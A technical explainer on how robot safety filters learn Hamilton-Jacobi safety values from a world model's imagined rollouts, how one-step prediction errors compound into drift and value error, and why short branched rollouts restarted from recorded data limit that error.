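# Compounding prediction error in safety values learned from a world model's imagined rollouts

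## How a safety value is learned from imagined futures

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller, or task policy, proposes an action, and the filter allows it if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safer action. It decides using a number called the safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A filter can learn this value from futures imagined by a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. Each prediction has some error and starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can compound over an imagined future and affect the safety value.

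The safety value predates world models. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to determine the states from which a controller can still keep a system safe. The classical method computes the value at every point on a grid of possible states, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that engineers have used it in practice on systems with at most six state variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning instead, in which a neural network learns the value by trial and error. This still requires a simulator, and no adequate one exists for many of the failures a household robot can cause, such as spilling the contents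 of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a learned world model as the simulator. They called the result a latent safety filter, and later work builds on it.

### A car that sees images

The simplest system in that paper is a simulated car. It drives at a fixed speed of one metre per second in a square arena two metres wide, with a round obstacle one metre wide in the middle. Twenty times a second, it turns left, turns right or goes straight. It receives a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and its heading, but not its coordinates.

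The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading straight for the centre of the obstacle can no longer avoid it once it is within about half a metre of the obstacle's edge. This happens about ten time steps before the collision, when the image doesn't yet show a failure. A useful safety value has to turn negative at this point rather than at the crash.

The world model that stands in for the simulator has two parts. An encoder summarises what the car has observed in a latent state z, a vector of numbers much smaller than the image. The latent dynamics take that state and an action a, and predict the next latent state:

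encoder: zₜ ~ E(zₜ | ẑₜ, oₜ)

latent dynamics: ẑₜ₊₁ ~ f(ẑₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t, and ~ means "drawn from", because both parts may produce a probability distribution. The hat marks a prediction, so ẑₜ is the predicted state, called the prior latent, which depends only on the previous latent state and action. When the next camera frame arrives, the encoder combines it with the prior to produce the posterior latent zₜ. If the car turns left, for example, the prior already places the obstacle further to the right, and the encoder uses the new image to correct any error in that prediction.

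For the car, Nakamura and colleagues used a recurrent state-space model, the design behind the Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, whose third generation appeared in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The model's latent state consists of a memory of 512 numbers and a random part of 32 numbers. At every step, a recurrent network computes the memory from the previous latent state and action, so the model can retain what a single image does not show. The model then samples the random part from a Gaussian distribution, computed either from the memory alone (the prior) or from the memory and the current image (the posterior).

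This model is trained with two loss terms. The first trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the latent state, which keeps the latent state informative. The second penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty moves the prior towards what the image shows and, with a smaller weight, moves the posterior towards what the dynamics can predict. For the car, the training data were 2,000 recorded drives with random steering, each at most 100 steps long.

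Once trained, the model can run without a camera. Its dynamics take a prior latent in place of a posterior, along with a chosen action, and predict the next latent. Repeating this step produces an imagined rollout. The one-step error is the distance between a predicted latent and the latent that the encoder infers when the real observation arrives. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) computes it as the Euclidean distance between ẑₜ and zₜ. In an imagined rollout, no observation arrives to correct this error, so the next step starts from it. Drift is the resulting gap between the imagined latent and the one that real observations would have given after the same actions.

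*DINO-WM* (2024) takes its latent states from DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures, and keeps that network frozen. In the version that Nakamura and colleagues ran on a real robot arm, each camera image becomes a grid of 256 patches with 384 numbers per patch, and a transformer predicts the next grid from the last three frames and actions. The posterior latent is the encoding of the current image, with no prior mixed in. The transformer is trained with teacher forcing, so it always receives the features of real past frames as input, and the loss compares its output with the features of the real next frame. Because the encoder is frozen, the target features for a given frame don't change during training. In a recurrent state-space model, the encoder and the dynamics train together, so the latent space can shift to become easier to predict.

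### Scoring failure

The latent state says nothing yet about danger. In classical reachability an engineer writes down a margin function, usually a signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside it. Nobody can write such a formula over a vector of 544 learned numbers. Nakamura and colleagues train the margin function l(z) as a classifier instead, from observations with the labels "safe" and "failed". For some small positive δ, the loss is

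average of max(0, δ − l(z)) over safe examples + average of max(0, δ + l(z)) over failed examples.

A safe example adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches δ, and a failed one adds nothing once its score falls to −δ. Without δ, a classifier that scored every state as zero would have zero loss. The simulator supplied the labels for the car. For a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, the lead author labelled 1,300 recorded trajectories by hand, marking the frame in each after which every frame showed a spill. The labelling took about two and a half hours.

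The sign of a learned margin means more than its size, which is not a distance in metres. Two equally bad states can receive very different scores as long as both scores are below −δ, so Nakamura and colleagues pass the score through a tanh function, which squeezes it between −1 and 1, before they learn a value from it.

The classifier also depends on what the latent state contains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and required the wax to stay at or below 72 °C. A filter whose world model received only colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials, while one whose model also received infrared images lifted it in time in all 20 trials. Temperature barely shows in a colour image, so the first model's latent state lacked that information before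 the model predicted anything. This fault is separate from drift, and a more accurate rollout would not fix it.

### From the margin to the safety value

The margin function scores the present. To score the future, take the lowest margin along the path ahead, and assume that the robot picks its actions to make that lowest margin as high as possible:

V(z₀) = max over policies of min{ l(z₀), l(z₁), l(z₂), … }

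V is positive if the robot can act in a way that avoids failure forever, and negative if it will fail whatever it does. Because the safety value depends on the minimum along a path, a single crash makes the value of the whole path negative. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead, so many good moments can outweigh a bad one.

The formula contains an infinite future, but it splits. No action can change the first margin, l(z₀). The minimum of all the remaining margins, under the best policy, is by definition the safety value of the next state, and the only open choice is the action that leads there. Writing z′ for the next state gives the safety backup:

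V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

The safety value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the best safety value reachable in one step. Suppose the car's present margin is 0.5, and the three steering choices lead to states with values of 0.2 (left), −0.3 (straight) and 0.1 (right). The best choice is left, so the value of the present state is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2. If all three had been negative, the present state's value would be negative too, even though the car is still clear of the obstacle. In this way, negative values spread backwards from the failure states to every state that inevitably leads to them.

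Nakamura and colleagues show the difference between the margin function and the safety value on a simulated arm that must pull a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one unsafe recording, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks had begun to tip, but the margin function didn't until step 28, when they had fallen.

When the dynamics are random, as in a recurrent state-space model, the backup uses the average of V(z′) over the possible next states. The filter therefore evaluates an action by its expected next value. Nakamura and colleagues mention a more cautious option, which is to use the worst value among several sampled next states.

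As a rule for learning, the backup has a defect, which is that more than one function satisfies it. Assign every state the same number, lower than any margin. The minimum on the right-hand side then always returns that number, and the equation holds, although this "value" condemns every state. Fisac and colleagues repaired this with a discount factor γ, a number below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

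If two estimates of the value differ by at most d before this update, they differ by at most γd after it. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same function from any starting estimate. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it stops immediately and only the present margin counts. With γ = 0.99, the value in the steering example becomes 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.203. Nakamura and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, which would bring this value even closer to 0.2. Over a long horizon, however, discounting can change whether a state is judged safe.

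Many robots must also get somewhere. The car might have to reach a parking bay without touching the obstacle on the way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the backup to such tasks. Let m(z) be a second margin, positive when the car is inside the bay. With positive still meaning success, the reach-avoid backup is

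V(z) = min{ l(z), max{ m(z), maxₐ V(z′) } }

and its discounted form is

V(z) = (1 − γ) min{ l(z), m(z) } + γ min{ l(z), max{ m(z), maxₐ V(z′) } }

The inner maximum counts the car as successful if it is already in the bay or can move to a state from which it can still get there. The outer minimum cancels that success if the car is touching the obstacle now. Solving for safety and arrival separately would misclassify some positions. From some, the car could reach the bay or could stay clear of the obstacle forever, but no single course reaches the bay without hitting the obstacle on the way. From others, the car will eventually crash whatever it does but can park first, which counts as a success.

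The original paper uses the opposite sign convention, so a negative value means success, and maximums and minimums are swapped. It also uses l for the target margin and g for the failure margin. Chen and colleagues likewise treat positive values as unsafe, so formulas from different papers need checking before they are compared.

### Training inside the model

A neural network has to approximate the safety value because no table can hold a value for every possible latent vector. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe the training loop in detail in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. The world model is already trained at this stage, and its weights stay fixed.

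The loop begins with a random observation from the recorded data, which the encoder turns into a posterior latent. A random vector might not correspond to anything the camera could see, though it would be simpler to produce. Kim and colleagues encode a recorded segment of five steps so that the model's memory contains some history.

From this starting point, the current safety policy picks an action and the latent dynamics predict the next state. The policy then acts on that prediction, and the cycle repeats up to a cap, which is between 16 and 30 steps in these three papers. Every state after the first is a prior latent, since an imagined future has no camera images. At each step the program computes the margin and stores the transition (z, a, l, z′) in a replay buffer, from which training draws random batches.

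The network that learns from these records is the critic, Q(z, a). It estimates the safety value of taking action a in state z and acting as safely as possible afterwards, so that V(z) is the highest Q over all actions. For each record in a batch, the discounted backup supplies a target:

y = (1 − γ) l + γ min{ l, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(z, a) and the target y. The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the value cover a future longer than any single rollout. A crash first lowers the value of the state just before it, later updates lower the value of the state before that, and over many thousands of updates the effect spreads to earlier states. Early in training, the estimates in the targets are mostly wrong. To stabilize training, Seo and colleagues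 keep two critics and compute the targets with slowly changing copies of them.

The same loop also produces the safety policy. The car has only three actions, so the program evaluates Q for each and picks the action with the highest value. A robot arm has infinitely many, so a second network, the actor, learns to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. Seo and colleagues train the actor with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards some randomness so that the actor keeps exploring. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the same method to a walking humanoid, with a transformer as the world model.

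After data collection, this loop runs entirely inside the world model, so the robot can crash thousands of times in imagination without a real crash. However, the critic learns only what is safe according to the model. Nakamura and colleagues demonstrated this by training a world model on drives in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting value classified states as unsafe whenever a right turn was the only escape, although the real car could turn right.

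### The filter at run time

When the robot is working, observations are available again, and the filter runs once per time step. The encoder combines the new image with the last prior and produces the posterior zₜ. The task policy proposes an action, the latent dynamics predict the state ẑₜ₊₁ to which it would lead, and the critic gives the value of that state:

if V(ẑₜ₊₁) > ε, execute the task policy's action; otherwise execute the safety policy's action.

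The threshold ε could in theory be zero, but in practice it is a small positive number that leaves room for numerical error and delay. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for the simulated arm and 0.3 for the real one, which ran at 15 steps a second. Engineers call such a filter least restrictive because it does not override the task policy until the last moment. It then switches abruptly between two controllers, so *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proposes a smoother correction. Kim and colleagues skip the prediction and compare Q(zₜ, aₜ) with the threshold directly.

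The car's three real state variables fit on a grid, so the learned safety value can be checked against an exact one. The two agreed in sign on 97.6% of states, compared with 98.0% for a value that the same software learned from the true coordinates and dynamics. Nakamura and colleagues also started the car from 250 states where the exact controller can guarantee safety. The image-based safety policy kept it clear of the obstacle in 240 of them, and the policy with access to the true state did so in 246. Using the world model therefore reduced performance only slightly here. But 2,000 random drives cover a two-metre arena thoroughly, and few real robots will have data that dense.

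Little drift builds up at run time, because the latent safety filter predicts a single step from a latent state that already includes the newest image. More can build up in other designs, such as model-predictive shielding, which Kim and colleagues also test. There, the model rolls out a whole sequence of proposed actions before the robot executes any of them, and a fallback plan takes over if the predicted chance of failure at any point is too high. A latent safety filter uses long rollouts during training, when the critic learns safety values from them. New camera images correct the latent state at run time, but they don't correct values the critic learned from rollouts that had drifted.

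## How a one-step prediction error reaches the safety value

An error in the world model can reach the safety value through drift or through backups. Latents late in an imagined rollout may have drifted so far from reality that no camera image would produce them, but the critic still learns values for them. In a backup, an error in a single predicted next state changes a training target, and later updates pass that change on to earlier states, even if every rollout is only one step long.

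A few lines of algebra give a worst-case bound for each route. In both bounds, ε is the largest one-step error, not the filter's threshold as it was above.

### How drift grows along a rollout

Given latent z and action a, the model predicts the next latent f(z, a), and F(z, a) is the latent the encoder would infer after the robot really took that action. We treat both as deterministic to keep the algebra short. The growth of drift also depends on a Lipschitz constant, L, the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. If the dynamics have L = 1.05, two latents that are 0.1 apart will be at most 0.105 apart after the same action.

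Let eₖ be the drift after k steps. The rollout starts from a posterior latent, so e₀ = 0. At each later step,

eₖ₊₁ = ‖f(ẑₖ, a) − F(zₖ, a)‖ ≤ ‖f(ẑₖ, a) − f(zₖ, a)‖ + ‖f(zₖ, a) − F(zₖ, a)‖ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

The middle expression inserts f(zₖ, a), the prediction that the model would have made from the real latent. This separates the old drift, which the model enlarges by a factor of at most L, from the new one-step error. Starting from zero, the bound is ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. Summing the series gives

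eₖ ≤ ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply kε when L = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| L | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.48 | 26 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 in the first row. When L is above 1, old errors keep growing. In the last row, the error from the first step may have grown 125-fold by step 100.

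Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for random dynamics too. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. They also showed that L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's, because the argument also works with F(ẑₖ, a) as the inserted term. The one-step error bound ε has to hold only at the real latents along the path if L is the model's constant, but at the imagined latents if L is the real system's.

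*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the same formula with an extra term, Lᵏe₀, for a rollout that starts from a wrong latent. This term would apply to a robot whose camera images arrive late.

A latent that has drifted can still be a useful training example if it represents a possible position. Suppose the imagined car is five centimetres to the left of where the real car would be after the same steering. A real car could be there too, so an accurate prediction from that position still gives the critic a correct training example. Drift does damage when the latent corresponds to no possible position, for example by placing half the obstacle in one spot and half in another. The margin function wasn't trained on such latents, so its score there is arbitrary. The dynamics model wasn't either, so its next error may be far larger than its errors on recorded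 data. Because the critic is a neural network that generalises between similar inputs, wrong values at impossible latents can also change its values at real ones. In a rollout of 30 steps, 29 of the 30 stored transitions start from a latent that no observation has corrected.

The bound also assumes that the imagined robot and the real one take the same actions. During training, the safety policy chooses each action based on the imagined latent. If drift makes the policy steer left when the real latent would have made it steer right, the two futures can separate much faster than the bound allows.

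### What drift does to the lowest margin

Drift directly affects a verdict when a program judges a whole sequence of planned actions, as in the model-predictive shielding that Kim and colleagues tested. Suppose the actions are fixed and the program estimates safety as the lowest margin along the imagined path. If the margin function has Lipschitz constant M, the imagined and real margins at step k differ by at most M·eₖ.

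Now find the step at which the real margin is lowest. The imagined margin at that step exceeds the real one by at most M times the largest drift, and the imagined minimum can't be higher than the imagined margin at any particular step. The imagined minimum is therefore too high by at most that amount. Swapping "real" and "imagined" shows that it is too low by at most the same amount:

|imagined minimum − real minimum| ≤ M · max eₖ

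Unlike the minimum, a sum of rewards accumulates the error from every step. If ε = 0.01, L = 1, and the margin and reward both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, then over 25 predicted steps the minimum is wrong by at most 0.25, the drift at the last step. The sum may be wrong by up to 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 3.25. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) contains a similar bound for an ordinary one-step model, in which the error in summed reward grows as H(H − 1)/2 over a horizon of H steps.

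This comparison somewhat overstates the minimum's advantage. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, a sum of 25 rewards can range over 50 units, while a minimum of margins in the same interval can range over only two. As a share of the possible range, the worst error is 6.5% for the sum and 12.5% for the minimum. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel in a sum but not in a minimum, which depends on a single step. The minimum does allow a simple test of the verdict. If the imagined minimum is 0.3 and the bound on its error is 0.25, the real path is safe. More steps weaken this guarantee only if they increase the largest drift.

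The test is useful only if M is fairly small, but a margin function trained as a classifier tends to jump between its safe and failed scores. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* reports that, across 100 simulated drives, the largest change in the margin from one time step to the next averaged 1.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. A training penalty on steep gradients reduced that average to 0.17. Without the penalty, a small drift near the edge of an obstacle can switch the classifier's output between safe and failed.

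### How backups pass errors on

When a car is three steps from an unavoidable crash, the target for the state just before the crash is based on one predicted latent. The target for the state before that is based on another predicted latent and on the value just learned, which already contains an error. This chain is the same whether the program imagined the transitions in one long rollout or in three one-step rollouts.

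To bound the total error, let V be the exact safety value under the real dynamics F, and let V̂ be the exact safety value under the model's dynamics f. Both use the same margin function and discount factor, and we assume the critic has learned V̂ perfectly. Let D be the largest difference between V̂ and V at any latent.

The two backups at a latent z share the term (1 − γ)l(z), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms differ only in the value of the next state. Taking a maximum over the same actions, or a minimum with the same margin, can't enlarge a difference, so

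|V̂(z) − V(z)| ≤ γ · maxₐ |V̂(f(z, a)) − V(F(z, a))|

Inserting V(f(z, a)), the real value of the predicted latent, splits the right-hand side in two. V̂ and V differ by at most D at the same latent. The real values of the predicted and actual next latents differ by at most L_V·ε, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. Therefore D ≤ γ(D + L_V·ε), which rearranges to

D ≤ γ·L_V·ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and L_V = 1, this fixed-point bound is 0.06 at γ = 0.85 and about 100 at γ = 0.9999, the discount factors with which Seo and colleagues begin and end the training of their robot-arm filters. The safety values lie between −1 and 1, so they can differ by at most 2. The bound exceeds 2 for discount factors above about 0.995, so it is uninformative there.

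The backup accumulates error over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about seven at γ = 0.85 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. The simulated car acts 20 times a second, so 10,000 steps are more than eight minutes of driving, yet the car passes or hits the obstacle within a second or two. Lowering the discount factor γ reduces the number of steps, but distant failures then have little effect on the safety value.

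The safety backup often stops an error from passing through, but the bound counts every one of those steps as if it never did. If a state's own margin is lower than the best value ahead, the minimum returns the margin, and an error in the future value has no effect unless it brings that value below the margin. Suppose the car comes closest to the obstacle eight steps from now and then drives away. The value of its present state depends on eight predictions and on the margin at the closest point. Errors in later predictions matter only if they create a lower minimum.

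For the discounted sum of rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, Asadi and colleagues prove a similar bound of γ·K·ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)), where K is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. The factor 1 − γL comes from adding up the drift over successive steps. When L is close to 1, this bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)², whereas the bound for the safety value contains only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) replaces the largest one-step error with the expected error, a less pessimistic measure. Expected error suits a robot that collects rewards, but a safety filter also has to be right in rare states, and a model with a small average error can still have a large error in the state before a crash.

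Training doesn't reveal errors of this kind. V̂ satisfies the backup exactly under the model's dynamics, so a critic that has learned V̂ perfectly has no training error, however wrong the model is. Cao and Bansal observed a related effect after deployment. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives over normal ground, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. At each step, they computed how far the critic's estimate exceeded the target from its own backup, which an existing filter uses as a warning sign. The car entered the patch at step 10, but the excess stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit the obstacle. The critic's estimate and its target came from the same wrong model, so they could match even when both were wrong about the car.

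### Why the safety value can be steep

The growth rate L does not appear in the fixed-point bound, but it affects the bound through L_V. Suppose two starting latents are a distance d apart and receive the same actions. After k steps they can be Lᵏd apart, so their margins can differ by M·Lᵏd. If the lowest margin occurs at that step, the safety values of the two starting latents can differ by the same amount. With L = 1.05, the factor Lᵏ is 3.4 after 25 steps and 131 after 100.

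*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* gives a precise result for the discounted value. If γL is below 1, then

L_V ≤ M · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)}

With γ = 0.85 and L = 1.05, the right-hand side is 1.4M. With γ = 0.9999, the condition fails when L exceeds 1.0001, so the theorem doesn't cover dynamics that spread latents apart even slightly. If L is at most 1, the bound on L_V is M, but M is large when the margin function is a classifier, so the numerical example's choice of L_V = 1 is optimistic.

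The steepness also has a physical cause. Just before the point where the car can no longer turn away in time, it is headed for a near miss, and just after that point it is headed for a crash. The two positions may be a centimetre apart and look almost identical to the camera, but a classifier can give the two futures nearly opposite scores. The filter's decision changes at the same point, so the value tends to be most sensitive to prediction error where its sign matters most.

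*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) analyses model-based value learning under a weaker assumption, that the value is smooth only within a small distance of the training data. The value can therefore be steep in regions far from the data without violating the assumption. This helps less at the edge of the safe set, because a filter needs training data close to that edge to learn where it lies.

Distances between latents also have no fixed physical meaning. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that a latent close to a plausible one may still represent a physically impossible outcome. An error of 0.01 might correspond to a slight change in lighting in one direction of latent space and a toppled block in another. Multiplying every latent by ten would multiply ε by ten and divide L_V by ten, so neither number means much on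 its own.

### Why worst-case bounds do not predict typical error

Nakamura and colleagues trained their car's safety value with γ = 0.9999. The fixed-point bound is useless at this γ, yet the value had the correct sign on 97.6% of states. The bound is valid, but it describes the worst case, in which every prediction is as wrong as possible and every error pushes the value in the same direction.

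The car example shows how much the growth bound can overstate drift. In each five-centimetre step, a small initial error in the model's heading shifts the car's predicted position slightly to one side. With position in metres and heading in radians, a single step can stretch the error by a factor of at most about 1.025. Over 100 steps, this compounds to a 12-fold bound. But if the car turns left as tightly as it can for those 100 steps, it drives almost exactly one full circle. Its predicted circle is slightly rotated but ends almost where it began, so the final error is within about 2% of the initial one. The bound is too large because it applies the worst-case stretch at every step, whereas on a circle the later steps undo the shifts from the earlier ones.

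Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested this with neural networks trained on small linear systems. They varied the system's eigenvalues, which determine whether repeated steps shrink or enlarge a disturbance. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, prediction error soon settled at a steady level. As they approached 1, accuracy deteriorated quickly, and beyond 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. This broadly matches the difference between small and large L, but eigenvalues and L can give different predictions. A system of the type they used can have eigenvalues of 0.25, so every disturbance eventually dies out, but still enlarge some disturbances by a few per cent in a single step. Its Lipschitz constant is then above 1, and the growth bound increases without limit while the real error levels off.

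Song and Cai found a much larger discrepancy in world models that predict the state of a network of connected nodes. Their calculated amplification factor, which plays the role of L, averaged from 8.7 for a chain of nodes to 225 for a network in which every node connects to every other. Even the smallest average would allow an error to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 32 steps, but in the typical run the measured error stayed almost flat between steps 4 and 32. The factor also didn't predict which models would diverge. All three runs diverged on a network type with a factor of 24, and none did on the fully connected network with a factor of 225. These results show that a large calculated constant is poor evidence of large drift. However, Song and Cai used small synthetic networks, so their measurements don't establish error levels or growth rates for robot world models.

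The typical error is still not a safe substitute for the bound, because a filter that is right in most states may be wrong in the ones that a particular task visits most often. The bounds are most useful for identifying what makes error grow: dynamics that drive nearby states apart, a value function that changes steeply between states, and a long chain of backups.

### False escapes and false failures

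Both bounds limit the size of the error but not its direction, which determines how the filter goes wrong. If an imagined rollout includes a failure that would not really happen, the safety value is lowered and the filter may interrupt a harmless action. The value is raised when the rollout shows an escape from a failure that is really unavoidable, so the filter may allow an action that leads to a crash.

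Seo and colleagues illustrate the false escape with a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle, so when the world model imagined one, its next prediction resembled the safe driving in that data. The predicted car jumped out of the rectangle and reappeared in a safe place, which a real car can't do.

The backup uses this predicted jump to compute the safety value. Suppose the car is at the edge of the rectangle, with a margin of 0.3, and can no longer avoid driving in. The next state's real value is −0.8, so the correct value at the edge is min{0.3, −0.8} = −0.8. But the model predicts a jump to a state with a value of 0.6, so the backup gives min{0.3, 0.6} = 0.3. The same backup then gives positive values to earlier states on the way to the rectangle. Seo and colleagues note that such errors can also prevent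 a filter from avoiding failures that the model has learned to predict. For example, when a car is about to hit the grey circle, the model might predict an escape through the purple rectangle, and the safety policy would then steer the real car into the rectangle.

Because the backup takes the maximum over actions, a false escape is more likely to affect it. Suppose the car has three steering choices, each with a true value of −0.2, and the model's error independently raises or lowers each value by 0.3 with equal probability. Each choice has an even chance of looking safe, but the probability that at least one does is 7/8. With ten choices, it is above 99.9%. A robot arm's actor network searches infinitely many actions, so training also draws it towards those that the critic rates highly because of an error.

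A false failure has less influence when the robot has several safe actions. In the earlier example with steering values of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, an error that lowers the first to −0.4 reduces the maximum only to 0.1, and the state still counts as safe. But if a state has only one safe action, one false failure can make the state count as unsafe. False failures can also affect every action at once if the model wrongly predicts danger throughout a region. Random errors in the margins also push the value down, because the minimum along a path selects the lowest score, even if that score is low by mistake. The maximum over actions has the opposite effect, and the backup alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

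The discounted safety value can never exceed the margin of the present state, which limits optimism. If the current image already shows a crash and the margin function assigns it a negative margin, no imagined escape can make the value positive. A false escape can therefore hide only failures that have yet to happen, but those are the failures a safety filter is meant to prevent. No corresponding limit stops a false failure from lowering the value of a state with a high margin.

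Some evidence suggests that Dreamer-type models overestimate rewards in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained these models on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. For each trained model, they generated imagined 50-step rollouts from 1,000 starting states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. The imagined rewards were systematically too high, but the predicted rewards were accurate when the models predicted one step at a time from latents that included new observations. The imagined rollouts also tended to move towards regions of latent space that were common in training. Berger and colleagues suggest that these regions coincided with successful behaviour, which would also explain the car's jump. However, they measured rewards, not safety values, and the direction of the bias may depend on the data.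 By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on failures could drift towards imagined failure.

Randomness in the world can make a safety value too optimistic even when the world model's predictions are accurate. Seo and Bajcsy tested a car subject to random pushes that changed its velocity by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. They counted a state as unsafe if the worst possible pushes would cause a crash. A standard latent safety filter, which averages over possible next states, judged 33.7% of the unsafe states to be safe and none of the safe states to be unsafe. Predicting the average more accurately wouldn't remove this error, because the filter would still be averaging the bad outcomes with better ones.

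They also tried a filter that sampled ten next states and used the one with the lowest value. It judged only 1.7% of unsafe states to be safe, but it also judged 16.2% of safe states to be unsafe. Taking the worst sample at every backup selects unlucky outcomes and may also select impossible ones. In another of Seo and Bajcsy's examples, driving straight past the obstacle is safe whatever happens, but a single implausible prediction in which the car swerves into it makes the action look dangerous. A filter that acts on such predictions can stop a robot from completing its task.

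### Falsely imagined arrivals

When the robot also has a target to reach, the model can make another optimistic error by predicting an arrival that wouldn't happen. The fixed-point bound still applies to the reach-avoid value, because the extra maximum with the target margin m(z) can't enlarge a difference either, but a false arrival can do more damage than a false escape.

Suppose a car has a safety margin of 0.5 and is outside its parking bay, so m(z) = −0.4. It can't reach the bay from here without a collision, and its best next state has a value of −0.1. Without discounting, the correct reach-avoid value is min{0.5, max{−0.4, −0.1}} = −0.1. If the model wrongly predicts that a left turn puts the car inside the bay, in a state with a value of 0.6, the backup becomes min{0.5, max{−0.4, 0.6}} = 0.5, and the current state counts as a success. Every earlier state from which the model predicts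 the car can reach this one without a collision then gets a positive value too.

In the avoid-only problem, a false escape makes a state look safe only if the imagined car can stay safe afterwards. If the car jumps clear of one obstacle and later hits another, the minimum still includes the crash. The reach-avoid problem ends on arrival, so a collision after the imagined arrival doesn't count. One prediction that wrongly places the car at the target is therefore enough to make the state look safe, however dangerous the car's real position would be.

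New camera images don't necessarily correct the mistake at run time. After the left turn, the encoder correctly encodes the car as still outside the bay. But if the critic has learned that another left turn from this new position also leads into the bay, its value stays positive, and the filter can keep approving left turns until the car has no safe action left.

The opposite error is a missed arrival, where the model predicts that the car stops just short of the bay when it would really get in. The value is then too low, and if this was the only way to succeed, the values of the states leading up to it also become negative. A falsely imagined collision on the way to the bay has the same effect.

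## The case for short imagined rollouts restarted from recorded data

An imagined rollout starts without drift because its first latent comes from a recorded observation, so one way to limit compounding error is to restart often. The program sets an imagination cap, which is the maximum number of steps in a rollout. When a rollout reaches the cap, the program encodes another recorded observation and starts a new rollout from it. In the worked example with a one-step error of 0.01 and L = 1.05, the bound on drift was 26 after 100 steps and 0.48 after 25. Four rollouts of 25 steps give the critic as many transitions as one rollout of 100, without the later steps where the bound is largest.

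Stopping a rollout early does little harm if bootstrapping works, because other rollouts, started from other recordings, have already trained the critic's estimate for the state where this one stops. Short rollouts also concentrate the training on latents like those the filter evaluates at run time, which are one step beyond a real camera image.

Recordings rarely contain the manoeuvres that a safety policy needs, which is a reason to imagine more than the single step that would be best by this reasoning. A car heading for the centre of the obstacle, at the last position from which it can still escape, has to turn one way for about 15 steps. Nakamura and colleagues picked each recorded steering action at random from three, so the chance that any given 15 steps were all left turns was about one in 14 million. Their 2,000 drives contain at most 200,000 steps, so the critic will almost certainly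 be trained on a complete evasive turn only in imagined rollouts. One-step rollouts could still be combined to cover the turn, but only if the recordings included positions and headings all along it. With a few more imagined steps, the policy can reach the positions and headings that are missing from the recordings.

### Branched rollouts

Start imagined rollouts from recorded states is an idea that predates latent safety filters. In 1990 Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, a reinforcement-learning scheme that imagines a single step from a state the agent has actually visited. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) extended this to k steps and called the result a branched rollout. Its algorithm, model-based policy optimisation, acts in the real environment, retrains its model on everything recorded so far, and imagines 400 short rollouts for every real step. Rollout length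 no longer depends on task length, which was 1,000 steps in the paper's experiments.

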